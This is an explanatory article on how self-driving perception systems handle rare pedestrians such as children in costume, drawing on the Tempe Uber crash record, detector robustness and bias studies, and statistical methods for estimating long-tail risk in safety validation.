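# Rare cases in self-driving perception: costumed pedestrians, the long tail and safety validation

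## What the car must recognise and what makes a case rare

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of a vehicle's driving without a human supervising from the driver's seat. It learns to recognise other road users mostly from recordings of earlier driving, but some of the people it must avoid hitting rarely appear in them. In October 2015, Google tried to record more of one such group, children in costume. In the days before Halloween, its self-driving team, which later became Waymo, had costumed children walk in front of its parked cars while the sensors ran, according to Engadget's *Google's self-driving cars are more cautious around kids* (2015). The children were those of employees. IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015) mentions a papier-mâché planet Jupiter with legs and a child dressed in painted cardboard boxes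 as Enderman, a character from the video game Minecraft.

Google's software at the time sorted the objects it detected into four classes (pedestrian, cycle, vehicle, other object) and used the class to predict what each object would do next. The engineers wanted examples of how children look and move in costume, so that the software would not mistake a child in a tall pointed hat for a go-cart with a cone-shaped antenna, to use IndustryWeek's example. Google also had its cars drive more cautiously around children, which they could do only after the software had recognised a child.

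Ordinary driving would have supplied few such examples. Korosec (2015), in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, reported that a fleet of 48 vehicles in two cities drove 10,000 to 15,000 autonomous miles a week. That averages roughly 1,400 to 2,100 miles a day, and Halloween is one day a year. The party was an easy way to collect more examples, though a parked car can record only what children look like and how they move, not how a child and a moving car respond to each other.

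### From sensor signals to a driving decision

Waymo's safety report (2020) divides driving into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? The perception system handles the second by turning sensor signals into a list of objects with positions, types and speeds.

The signals come from three main kinds of sensor. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, which gives the distance and shape of surfaces. Radar does the same with radio waves, measures speed well, and keeps working in rain and fog. Cameras supply colour and texture, so the system relies on them to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. For the cardboard Enderman, lidar would detect the shape of a stack of boxes about as tall as a child, radar would measure a walking speed, and the cameras would record painted cardboard.

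The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber's software worked at the time. The software first detected an object, then tracked it, calculated its heading and velocity, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It assigned the object a goal based on its class and location. For example, an object classified as a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then used the goal and the tracking history to generate several possible paths for the object. If one of those paths crossed the car's own, the system changed its motion plan or started to avoid the hazard.

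If a car misclassifies an object, it can also mispredict where the object will go and fail to brake. Uber's software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other". It treated their current position as fixed and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. When an object's class changed, the software also stopped using its earlier tracking history to predict its path. So if this software had classed the child in boxes as "other", it would have treated a child about to step off the kerb as a stationary object beside the road. In Tempe, the NTSB found, the system classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and did not correctly predict her path. Uber changed its path prediction after the crash, so this does not describe any car on the road now.

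Some newer systems do not keep these steps in separate programs. In the design that Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes, one large model fuses camera, lidar and radar signals and produces objects together with "embeddings", lists of numbers that carry detail the object list leaves out. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. Waymo trains these stages jointly, and a separate layer on board checks each trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla went further towards a single model, scrapping its older code for an end-to-end architecture in which one network goes from sensor input to driving output. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut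 to self-driving* (2026) that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He is not a neutral source, but someone who has to check a car has a practical reason to prefer a system that outputs objects along the way, since they can at least check whether a child is missing from the object list.

Under either design, the learned parts depend on their training data. Engineers supply recordings, usually with labels, rather than writing a definition of a pedestrian, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the data. It is therefore uncertain what the model will do with something unlike the recordings. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, made this point to a NASA workshop with a diagram in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018). He put traditional software validation beside some parts of the vehicle's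 software and a run-time safety checker beside others, but he put three question marks beside the machine-learned part.

### Edge case, out-of-distribution, long tail

In everyday industry talk, an edge case is something odd. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) found no unified definition in the research literature. It defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention, where rare situations still occur often enough to be a problem for a full-scale fleet. The definition includes "novel" because new things need not be rare. Electric scooters, for example, were an edge case when they arrived in cities but soon became common. Some researchers reserve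 "corner case" for a difficult combination of ordinary conditions, but many use the two terms interchangeably.

Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an **edge case** as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not a person would find it unusual. This definition is more useful to validators than one based on oddness, because they can search a data set for children in boxes, whereas two engineers may never agree on what is odd.

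Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, write the same idea as a formula. Take a new sensor observation *x* whose correct label is *y*, and let P_D be the distribution of observations and labels in the training set D. The observation is a corner case if and only if

P_D(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0.

They separate two ways for this to happen. In a *semantic* case, an unfamiliar object appears in a scene that otherwise looks normal, such as Jupiter with legs on a familiar street. In a *covariate* case, the whole input changes, as when fog covers the image, but the objects in it stay familiar. Under the formula, a case stops being a corner case once its data go into the training set, and the same child can be a corner case for one company's car but not for another's. The formula is less exact in practice because it doesn't specify how near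 to zero is near enough. Practically no two camera images are identical, so somebody also has to choose a measure of similarity. Schmidt and colleagues estimate it partly from the distance to the nearest training examples inside the model's own representation.

An input is **out-of-distribution** when it differs statistically from the training data, so that performance measured on data similar to the training data does not carry over to it. Koopman's example is a car trained only on sunny days that then drives in rain. A high score on sunny test images is not evidence that the car will perform well in rain.

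He then distinguishes several situations that the word tends to cover. Suppose the training data form two clusters, dry roads and wet roads. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls in the *gap* between them, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet. A frozen or flooded road is a far *outlier*, and the model has no basis for a response. The usual remedy for both is more data.

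A dry road with spilled oil on it is harder. It is a *legitimate but very rare event*, which belongs to the real distribution that the data are meant to sample but is too uncommon to appear in the recorded data. Koopman compares this to estimating lottery odds from a million purchased tickets, which will probably not include a single million-dollar prize. Collecting more of the same data is a very slow way to find such events. The last kind is a *new combination of familiar things*, whose parts are all well represented in the data but whose arrangement is not.

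A **long tail**, or heavy tail, is a pattern in which very many kinds of event, each rare, together make up a substantial share of all events. In Safe Autonomy's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that if surprises follow this pattern, developers who drive until something fails and then fix it may never find them all. The risk from the tail can be calculated, but only from numbers that nobody knows well.

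Koopman claims that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by the car shows by definition that it met an edge case. This is too broad to be useful, because it makes "edge case" another name for a mistake and cannot guide a search for problems before they happen. The definition is useful when someone can check the data beforehand.

### Four people at the roadside

Children in yellow raincoats are a common sight in wet weather, but Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction zones. Koopman describes such a system as having learned to treat anything yellow as a road sign. The training data included people and yellow objects, but not people dressed in yellow. If the data also included no rain, the whole image was unfamiliar too, so a child in a yellow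 raincoat can be both a semantic and a covariate case.

A person in an inflatable dinosaur suit is the opposite case, because any driver would find it strange but the car may be able to handle it. In 2019 Waymo published camera footage of people in such suits in Arizona, and wrote that its system recognises that something strange is going on and proceeds more cautiously. This is a company's description of its own product, and it includes no measurements. If the description is right, the car could handle the dinosaur suits, and perhaps its training data even included examples. Whether a case is rare also depends on the place and date. Koopman's list of local events that a driver should know about includes Halloween and Anthrocon, a Pittsburgh convention where many visitors dress as animals, so a person in a fox costume at a crossing is not unusual there that weekend.

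Newer models make it harder to say what the training data include. Waymo now uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's general-purpose model Gemini, to help with rare scenes, and a model of that kind may well have been trained on images of dinosaur suits that no Waymo car ever drove past. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that these models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own. An example in the wider training set therefore does not guarantee that the fast part of the system will detect a person in such a suit in time.

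The road worker with a stop sign involves no new objects, since any good training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If the pole stands in the ground and the person is only resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The car could therefore do the wrong thing even if its perception system labelled every object correctly. The example also shows a limit of the formula. Schmidt and colleagues define their cases one sensor sample at a time and leave sequences, such as a worker turning a sign, to future work.

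A pedestrian may also wear a shirt with a stop sign printed on it. Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, tried this on Waymo's cars, and they stopped. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) lists the test under May 2024. Some viewers objected that a car would stop for anyone who seemed about to step into traffic, so Carr repeated the test from the sidewalk, and Carscoops reports that a car stopped again. Results at night were mixed, possibly because a shirt reflects less light than a real sign. Carr guessed that the car took him for a construction worker with a sign, and Waymo had not commented. This was a stunt rather than an experiment, and stopping unnecessarily is a safer error than failing to stop. It still leaves Koopman's question of whether a car would treat a student with such a shirt, or with a stop sign decal on a backpack, as a pedestrian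 or as a stop sign.

So a case can be common for people but rare in the training data, or the reverse. Koopman's other examples are heavy parkas in summer and high-visibility vests for a car whose developers kept it away from construction zones. Schmidt and colleagues point to a published classification that treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have sold systems that drive only in traffic jams. Google's party produced the reverse case, since its cars recorded a pedestrian dressed as an Enderman, which most drivers have never seen.

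### The validator's task

Validation means gathering evidence that a system is acceptably safe in real use, which is different from checking that it meets its specification. A car can pass every test in a specification that requires it to avoid pedestrians and still fail on one dressed in cardboard boxes. The validator cannot list all such pedestrians. Waymo itself calls it impossible to find every edge case on the road, and Koopman agrees. He asks whether developers can catch enough of them that we are willing to accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after they have addressed all the known problems. He thinks robotaxis have not reached that point and may easily need another decade. Waymo points to its safety record, which it says already shows safer roads in the cities it serves. Both could be right, since a fleet can have a good average record so far even if there are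 many cases it has not yet met.

A validator first needs to learn how, and how often, perception fails on people who look unusual, and then estimate the total risk from rare cases. Miles driven and crash records can confirm part of that estimate. The validator then has to reduce the risk by collecting rare cases, retraining on them and checking that the fix holds, and by simulating those that are too scarce to collect or too dangerous to stage. Some cases will still be missed, so the car also has to detect when something on the road is unfamiliar and slow down or request help from a remote human. The safety case can be written only after these steps. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Critics will test any claim in it that a case is too rare to matter, and the public will judge the argument again if a car kills someone.

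## How perception fails on a person who looks unusual

Suppose the child in painted cardboard boxes steps off the kerb in front of a moving car, and the car does not brake. The software may have missed the child, or detected the child and labelled the boxes as a bin. It may have switched between labels, or chosen the right label and predicted the wrong path. Or perception and prediction may both have worked, but the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, gave the child too little weight. These failures would look the same to a bystander, but engineers need to know which one occurred because the fixes differ. More pictures of costumed children may correct a wrong label, for example, but they will not fix a planner that gives too little weight to a correctly labelled child.

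### What a costume changes for each sensor

A camera-based detector learns what people look like from labelled pictures, and most of the people in them have a visible head, shoulders and two legs. A cardboard-box costume hides the shoulders, waist and knees and puts flat painted surfaces where the detector would normally find clothing. At night the camera depends on the light the costume reflects. A black cape may leave only a pale face visible, and a reflective strip may show up as a bright band with no visible body around it.

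Colour affects lidar much less, although very dark cloth returns less of the laser light and shiny foil can deflect the pulse away from the sensor. A box costume affects lidar more, because it makes the child's shape wider and closes the gap between the legs. At long range only a few laser points land on a child, and those from a box costume could just as well come from a bin.

Radar is probably the sensor that cardboard affects least. The radio waves that car radars use pass mostly through dry cardboard and thin fabric and reflect off the body underneath. A costume covered in foil would itself return a strong echo. A walking person's arms and legs move at different speeds from the torso, and some systems use the resulting pattern in the radar signal to recognise pedestrians. A stiff costume that makes the wearer shuffle would weaken this pattern. These are expectations based on how the sensors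 work, not measurements of costumes.

A car can correctly detect a pedestrian and still misjudge the person's height. A child in a tall pointed hat might measure as tall as an adult, and a car like Google's would then drive without the extra caution it reserved for children.

### From a missed child to a discounted one

A detector marks the places where an object might be, gives each a score, and keeps those above a threshold. A child the detector misses has often scored just below the threshold. Engineers could lower the threshold, but more shadows and signposts would then pass it too, and the car would brake for obstacles that are not there, which is known as phantom braking. In his 2018 NASA slides, Koopman showed a detector that missed a person next to a light pole and a person in front of a dark vehicle. The background caused these failures by making the person's outline harder to separate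 from the surroundings. A costume can have the same effect by changing the outline itself.

Even if the score is high enough, the child can get the wrong label. Software like Uber's from 2018 would treat a child labelled "other" as a stationary object. Google's engineers had a different mistake in mind, labelling the child as a go-cart with an antenna. The software would then at least predict movement, but probably along the road, when the child is walking across it.

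The label can also change from moment to moment. The software reclassifies each object many times a second, and as the child turns, the cardboard may hide legs that were visible in the previous frame. This does the most harm in a design like Uber's, which discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

Even when software labels a child correctly and steadily, it can mispredict where the child will go. *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019) warned that much if not all research on how pedestrians and automated vehicles interact assumed a fully able-bodied pedestrian. Software built on that assumption could mispredict how a wheelchair user will cross the street. Costumes can also restrict a child, though less severely. The US motoring organisation AAA advises families to choose costumes that do not block a child's vision (Mathews, 2026). A child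 whose mask points towards the car may not have seen it, so a model that treats a turned head as a sign that the pedestrian has noticed the car could wrongly predict that the child will wait.

The remaining component is the planner, which engineers often make slow to act on a sudden alarm because a car that brakes hard for every false alarm endangers the traffic behind it. If the alarm is real, the delay leaves the car less distance to brake. A newer worry is that planners built on general-purpose language models may treat some pedestrians worse than others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether language models and vision-language models make different yielding decisions for different pedestrians. According to its title, such models can inherit the biases of human drivers, whose yielding is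 known to vary with the pedestrian's race and gender. The benchmark does not cover costumes, but it shows how a car could identify a person correctly and still treat that person worse. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so the result applies more to proposed designs than to its present cars.

### Confident and wrong

One might hope that a classifier would at least report low confidence when it meets a child in boxes. Often it does not, and the reason lies in how it calculates confidence. A typical classifier computes a raw score *z* for each class it knows, and then converts the scores into numbers that look like probabilities:

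p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The results always add up to one over the known classes. In an invented example using Google's four classes, if the boxes score 5 for vehicle, 2 for other object, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for cycle, the formula gives "vehicle" a confidence of 93%. That figure compares "vehicle" only with the three alternatives, so it does not measure whether the child looks much like any vehicle in the training data.

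Confidence falls when two classes score about the same, as with an object halfway between a pedestrian and a cyclist. An object unlike anything in the training data need not produce a tie. It may even produce larger scores, because many networks extend the trends they learned in roughly straight lines beyond their training data. If all four scores in the example double, the confidence in "vehicle" rises from 93% to 99.7% without any new evidence.

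An "other object" class does not solve this, because engineers train it on examples too, perhaps bins, barriers and debris, and a child in costume may resemble those no more than it resembles a car. Checking the confidence figures against recordings does not help much either. An engineer can confirm that labels with 93% confidence are right about 93% of the time, but the result holds only for objects like those recorded.

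Koopman says that machine learning by nature tends to be over-confident on edge cases, which he considers a huge technical challenge for robotaxis. A robotaxi that relies on remote assistance has to request it. If the software classifies the child as a vehicle with 99.7% confidence, a rule that requests help only when confidence is low will not trigger. Developers have other ways to flag unfamiliar input, but none is a complete solution.

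### Yellow clothing, blur and haze

The problem Koopman's team found with people in bright yellow clothing may well have the same cause. Training rewards any rule that separates the classes in the data, so a system trained without examples of people in yellow can learn that yellow means a sign. It could then miss the person, or label them as a sign with high confidence. Koopman mentions the finding in a footnote and gives no numbers, so it is unclear how often the system failed, or whether it missed people entirely or only at a distance. The finding is good evidence that clothing made for visibility can cause this kind of mistake, but it doesn't show how common the mistake is today.

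*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), by Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues including Koopman, tested several of the best person-detection systems of the time on ordinary images and on altered versions of them. Some alterations changed the whole image uniformly. Others simulated haze and defocus, using distance data from stereo images so that the effect varied with distance as it does in reality. In some cases, performance dropped catastrophically after changes that a person would barely notice. Results on the simpler alterations could sometimes predict how a detector would perform on the realistic ones, which is useful to testers who have no distance data.

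For the worst images, *Putting image manipulations in context* reports how many false detections per image one would have to accept to still detect the person. For a detector called MS-CNN, that number rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 under moderate blur and haze. Suppose a threshold that finds the person in the clear image also lets through one false detection in 10,000 images, or about one every 17 minutes at ten images a second. After the alteration, a threshold low enough to find the same person would let through between one and 100 false detections every second. No car could drive with that many, so in practice the person would go undetected.

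These were the images on which the detector's performance changed most, so they show how bad the failure can get, not how bad it typically is. The team also altered the images rather than people's clothes. A year later, in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) built three sets of artificially degraded images, one of them from the street scenes in the Cityscapes data set, and found that performance dropped severely across a range of standard detectors. A trick-or-treater on a foggy evening would combine a degraded image with an unfamiliar outline, which neither experiment tested.

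### The last six seconds in Tempe

The best public record of perception failing on a real person comes from the crash in Tempe. The woman wore ordinary clothes rather than a costume: a dark coat, jeans and white shoes. She was pushing a red bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. People and bicycles are both familiar, but a person walking beside a bicycle across several lanes is less common. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did from the car's recorded data. The car was travelling at 44 mph when the software first detected her.

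| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
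| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path |

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, whereas she becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact. The errors began when the software kept changing her label. Each time it did, it dropped her earlier positions, so it couldn't estimate her movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software had new positions to use, but it combined them with the goal of travelling along the lane and predicted that she would move alongside the car. She was walking towards the car's lane, but for about four seconds none of the predicted paths reached it.

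The label "bicycle" was partly correct but did not help, because the software predicted that a bicycle would follow the lane. The label "pedestrian" might not have been enough either. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could use only their observed speed to predict that they would cross. If the label had kept switching between "pedestrian" and something else, the software would have lost that speed at each change.

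The car had room to stop. It was 243 feet (about 74 metres) away 3.9 seconds before impact. Uber limited both the force of automatic braking, to 7 metres per second squared, and how fast it could build up. Within those limits, a car at that speed needs roughly 42 metres to stop. A correct prediction at that moment would have left about 30 metres to spare.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software registered an object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it to the right. By 1.2 seconds it predicted that the woman would be fully in the car's path, so that plan no longer worked, and braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the crash. From this point the failure was in the planner. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software held back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to verify the hazard and give the human operator time to take over. The software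 then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

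After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is a reasonable check of the repair, but the engineers already knew the details of the case. Volvo, which made the car, simulated its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

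For the child in boxes, the most useful of these changes is keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changes. A costume that makes the label keep changing does less harm if the software still tracks a solid object moving towards the road.

### Children, poses and reflective strips

Later tests found that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) concluded that the best detectors of its day performed clearly worse on children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors and again found a notable difference by age, but no significant difference on average by gender or skin tone. The gap in miss rates between light-skinned and dark-skinned people averaged 0.44%. At night, however, six of the eight detectors were significantly worse at detecting women. Low light also made the detectors worse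 in general. Both the age gap and the effect of low light matter for trick-or-treaters, who are mostly children and are out around dusk or later.

Pose also affects detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose detector, on street images with detailed labels for body position. The detectors did worse on people with parallel legs or straight elbows and on people seen from the side. Hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the upper body or head. A box costume hides the knees and keeps the arms straight, and a ghost's sheet covers the legs completely. A wheelchair user's legs are usually parallel, and the chair may hide part of them. At least some of these effects probably carry over to people in costume and wheelchair users, but this is an inference, because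 searches of the research literature turned up no detector tests on either group.

Odd clothing alone may matter less than expected. *AdvTiles* (2026) studies clothing patterns designed to defeat person detectors and uses ordinary camouflage clothing for comparison. The camouflage had almost no effect on detection from any angle. A costume that changes the body's outline is a harder test, because camouflage leaves the head, arms and legs in their usual places and was probably common in the detectors' training data.

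Clothing can prevent some cars on sale from braking for a pedestrian. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, describes tests of automatic emergency braking in human-driven cars in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). It drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy that crossed the track in different clothes and under different lighting, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, which road workers wear so that drivers will notice them.

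The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one. In that run the dummy wore reflective strips under dim lighting, and the car still slowed by more than 80%, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). So equipment already on sale could do the task. The Mazda's results are harder to explain, because it did better when the dummy wore a reflective jacket than when it wore black, but with the dummy in white it slowed less as the lighting got brighter. A tester who tried only the jacket might have concluded that reflective clothing helps.

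In AAA's nighttime tests, similar systems avoided none of the collisions with ordinary pedestrians in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. With high-visibility clothing, the results varied widely by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Ed Olson of May Mobility told Tech Brew that general-purpose vision algorithms "do a pretty good job" with odd-looking things, and that human behaviour is harder. He may be right, though he runs a company that sells the technology. The published tests are not enough to tell whether he is right about costumes, because they use either research detectors on camera images or emergency braking in ordinary cars, whereas many robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar. Outsiders cannot currently check how much robotaxi companies have reduced the problem for a child dressed in boxes.

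### Crashes involving costumes

Searches of news reports found no automated-vehicle crash attributed to a costume. This is only weakly reassuring, because few children in costume have crossed in front of a robotaxi. According to Safe Kids Worldwide figures that Mathews cites, a child's risk of being hit and killed by a car more than doubles on Halloween, but humans drive nearly all the cars on the road that night.

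In the nearest case, which did not involve a costume, a Waymo car hit a child outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo said in a statement, reprinted in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, that the child suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV. The company says that its system detected the child as soon as any part of the child emerged, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, as saying that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed.

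If Waymo's account is accurate, perception worked, and the question for investigators is whether 17 mph was slow enough beside a parked SUV at a school. At that speed a car covers about 7.6 metres a second. If a costume had made the system take half a second longer to tell the child emerging from behind the SUV from a cardboard box, the car would have travelled nearly four metres further before braking.

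## Estimating how much risk the rare cases carry together

How much a child in cardboard boxes adds to a robotaxi's overall risk depends on how often the car meets such a child, how often it then fails to cope, and how much harm follows. A validator can write the total risk per mile as a sum over all kinds of event:

R = Σ_i λ_i · p_i · s_i

Here λ_i is the number of times per mile that the car meets an event of kind *i*, p_i is the probability that it mishandles the event, and s_i is the average harm when it does.

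A rare kind of encounter can add as much risk as a common one because the car has had less chance to learn to handle it. In an invented example, a pedestrian in ordinary clothes steps into the car's path once every 1,000 miles, and the car mishandles one such encounter in a million. A child in costume steps out once every 10 million miles, and the car mishandles one such encounter in a hundred. Each kind causes one failure per billion miles, although encounters with a costumed child are 10,000 times rarer.

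Many rare hazards can together carry more risk than a few common ones. Suppose ten familiar hazards each cause one serious injury per billion miles, while 50,000 rare ones each cause one per trillion miles. The familiar hazards then cause ten injuries per billion miles and the rare ones cause 50. An engineer who addressed the ten largest hazards would have dealt with only a sixth of the risk, even though each remaining hazard would look negligible.

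The rates are easy to get wrong because the things that make a case dangerous often occur together. Suppose one pedestrian in a thousand is a child out after dark, and one in a thousand wears a costume. Multiplying the two gives one costumed child after dark per million pedestrians. But if most people in costume are children out on Halloween evening, the true figure is closer to one in a thousand. ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without a part failing, requires developers to allow for such dependence, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

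The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so shrinking the "unknown and hazardous" area does not necessarily reduce the risk by the same proportion. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but does not give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, so developers have to find these themselves.

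### Koopman's two examples

Koopman used two examples in his 2018 NASA slides to show how much depends on numbers that developers cannot see directly. In both, the car has one surprise per million miles, and the developers drive a billion test miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. A surprise is an event that the developers did not anticipate and that the system handles unsafely. The examples differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are.

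| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| All kinds together occur once per | 1 million miles | 1 million miles |
| Surprises expected during testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different kinds found | Practically all 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | About 0.05 | About 990 |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind found | More than 20 billion | 1.01 million |

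Koopman gives the rates and the final figure of 1.01 million. The other figures follow if surprises occur independently and at a constant average rate. The chance of never meeting a given kind in *M* miles is then exp(−λM), where λ is the average rate per mile for that kind.

If there are 100 kinds, the developers see each one about ten times. The chance of missing a particular kind is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of missing at least one of the hundred is about 0.5%. Koopman says that, with luck, they fix all the bugs.

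With 100,000 kinds, the developers would expect to meet each one only 0.01 times, so about 1% of the kinds turn up. They find and fix 995 problems, ten times as many as in the other example, but make little progress because about 99,005 kinds remain. Even if every repair works, the car now has a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

Both examples are unrealistic because all the kinds in each are equally common. A mixture better illustrates what Koopman calls the heavy-tail ceiling. Suppose half the surprises come from 50 of the more common kinds and half from 50,000 of the rarer kinds. The first billion miles of testing and fixing removes nearly all the more common kinds and doubles the distance between surprises, to 2.02 million miles. The second billion raises it only to 2.04 million. Developers who extrapolated from the first billion would greatly overestimate the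 improvement from the second.

Iterative improvement can make progress on some long tails, though slowly. Suppose the *k*th most common kind of rare case occurs 1/*k*² as often as the most common, so the second occurs a quarter as often and the third a ninth as often. The rate of new surprises is then roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the miles driven, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many miles. *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post that uses a self-driving car as an example, concludes that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails, which is too strong as a general rule. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) is more careful, saying that with a heavy tail it might be economically infeasible to find enough of the unknown hazards.

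### Kinds seen exactly once

If developers left the software unchanged during the test, they would log about 1,000 surprises in either example, so they would need to look at the repeats to tell which situation they are in. With 100 kinds of surprise, each would appear about ten times, while with 100,000 kinds, almost every entry would be new.

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians' work of I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, turns this into a number. If N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in *M* miles, then

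rate of surprises of kinds not yet seen ≈ N₁ / M

The chance of seeing a kind with rate λ exactly once is λM·exp(−λM), so the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, called singletons, is the sum of that expression over all kinds. The chance of not seeing the kind at all is exp(−λM), so the expected contribution of unseen kinds to the surprise rate is the sum of λ·exp(−λM) over all kinds, which equals the expected number of singletons divided by M. A validator can therefore estimate the rate of unseen surprises by dividing the observed number of singletons by M, without knowing how many kinds exist or how often each occurs.

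With 100 kinds, the expected number of singletons is 100 × 10 × exp(−10), or about 0.05, so the log will probably contain none. With 100,000 kinds, the expected number is 100,000 × 0.01 × exp(−0.01), or about 990. Dividing by a billion miles gives one unseen surprise per 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. The random error on that estimate is about 3%.

The estimate does not show how much further testing would help. Koopman's 100,000 kinds would produce about 1,000 singletons, but so would ten million kinds that are each a hundred times rarer. The number of kinds seen exactly twice indicates how fast the unseen rate will fall. The developers would expect about five such kinds in Koopman's case and probably none in the longer tail.

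The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of surprise. If a child dressed as Enderman and a child dressed as a cardboard robot are two kinds, nearly every surprise becomes a singleton, a kind seen only once, and the tail looks enormous. Grouping both as "odd-looking pedestrian" removes the singletons and makes the problem look solved. A sensible rule is to treat two surprises as the same kind if one fix would work for both, but engineers may not know whether it does until they have made the fix.

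Another difficulty is that fixing problems during the test inflates the estimate. If a repair works, that kind of surprise never recurs, so it appears in the log only once, however common it was. In the example with 100 kinds, the developers would record 100 apparent singletons and estimate one unseen surprise per 10 million miles, when the true rate is at most one per 20 billion miles. They can avoid this by continuing to log encounters with each known kind after the repaired car can handle them safely.

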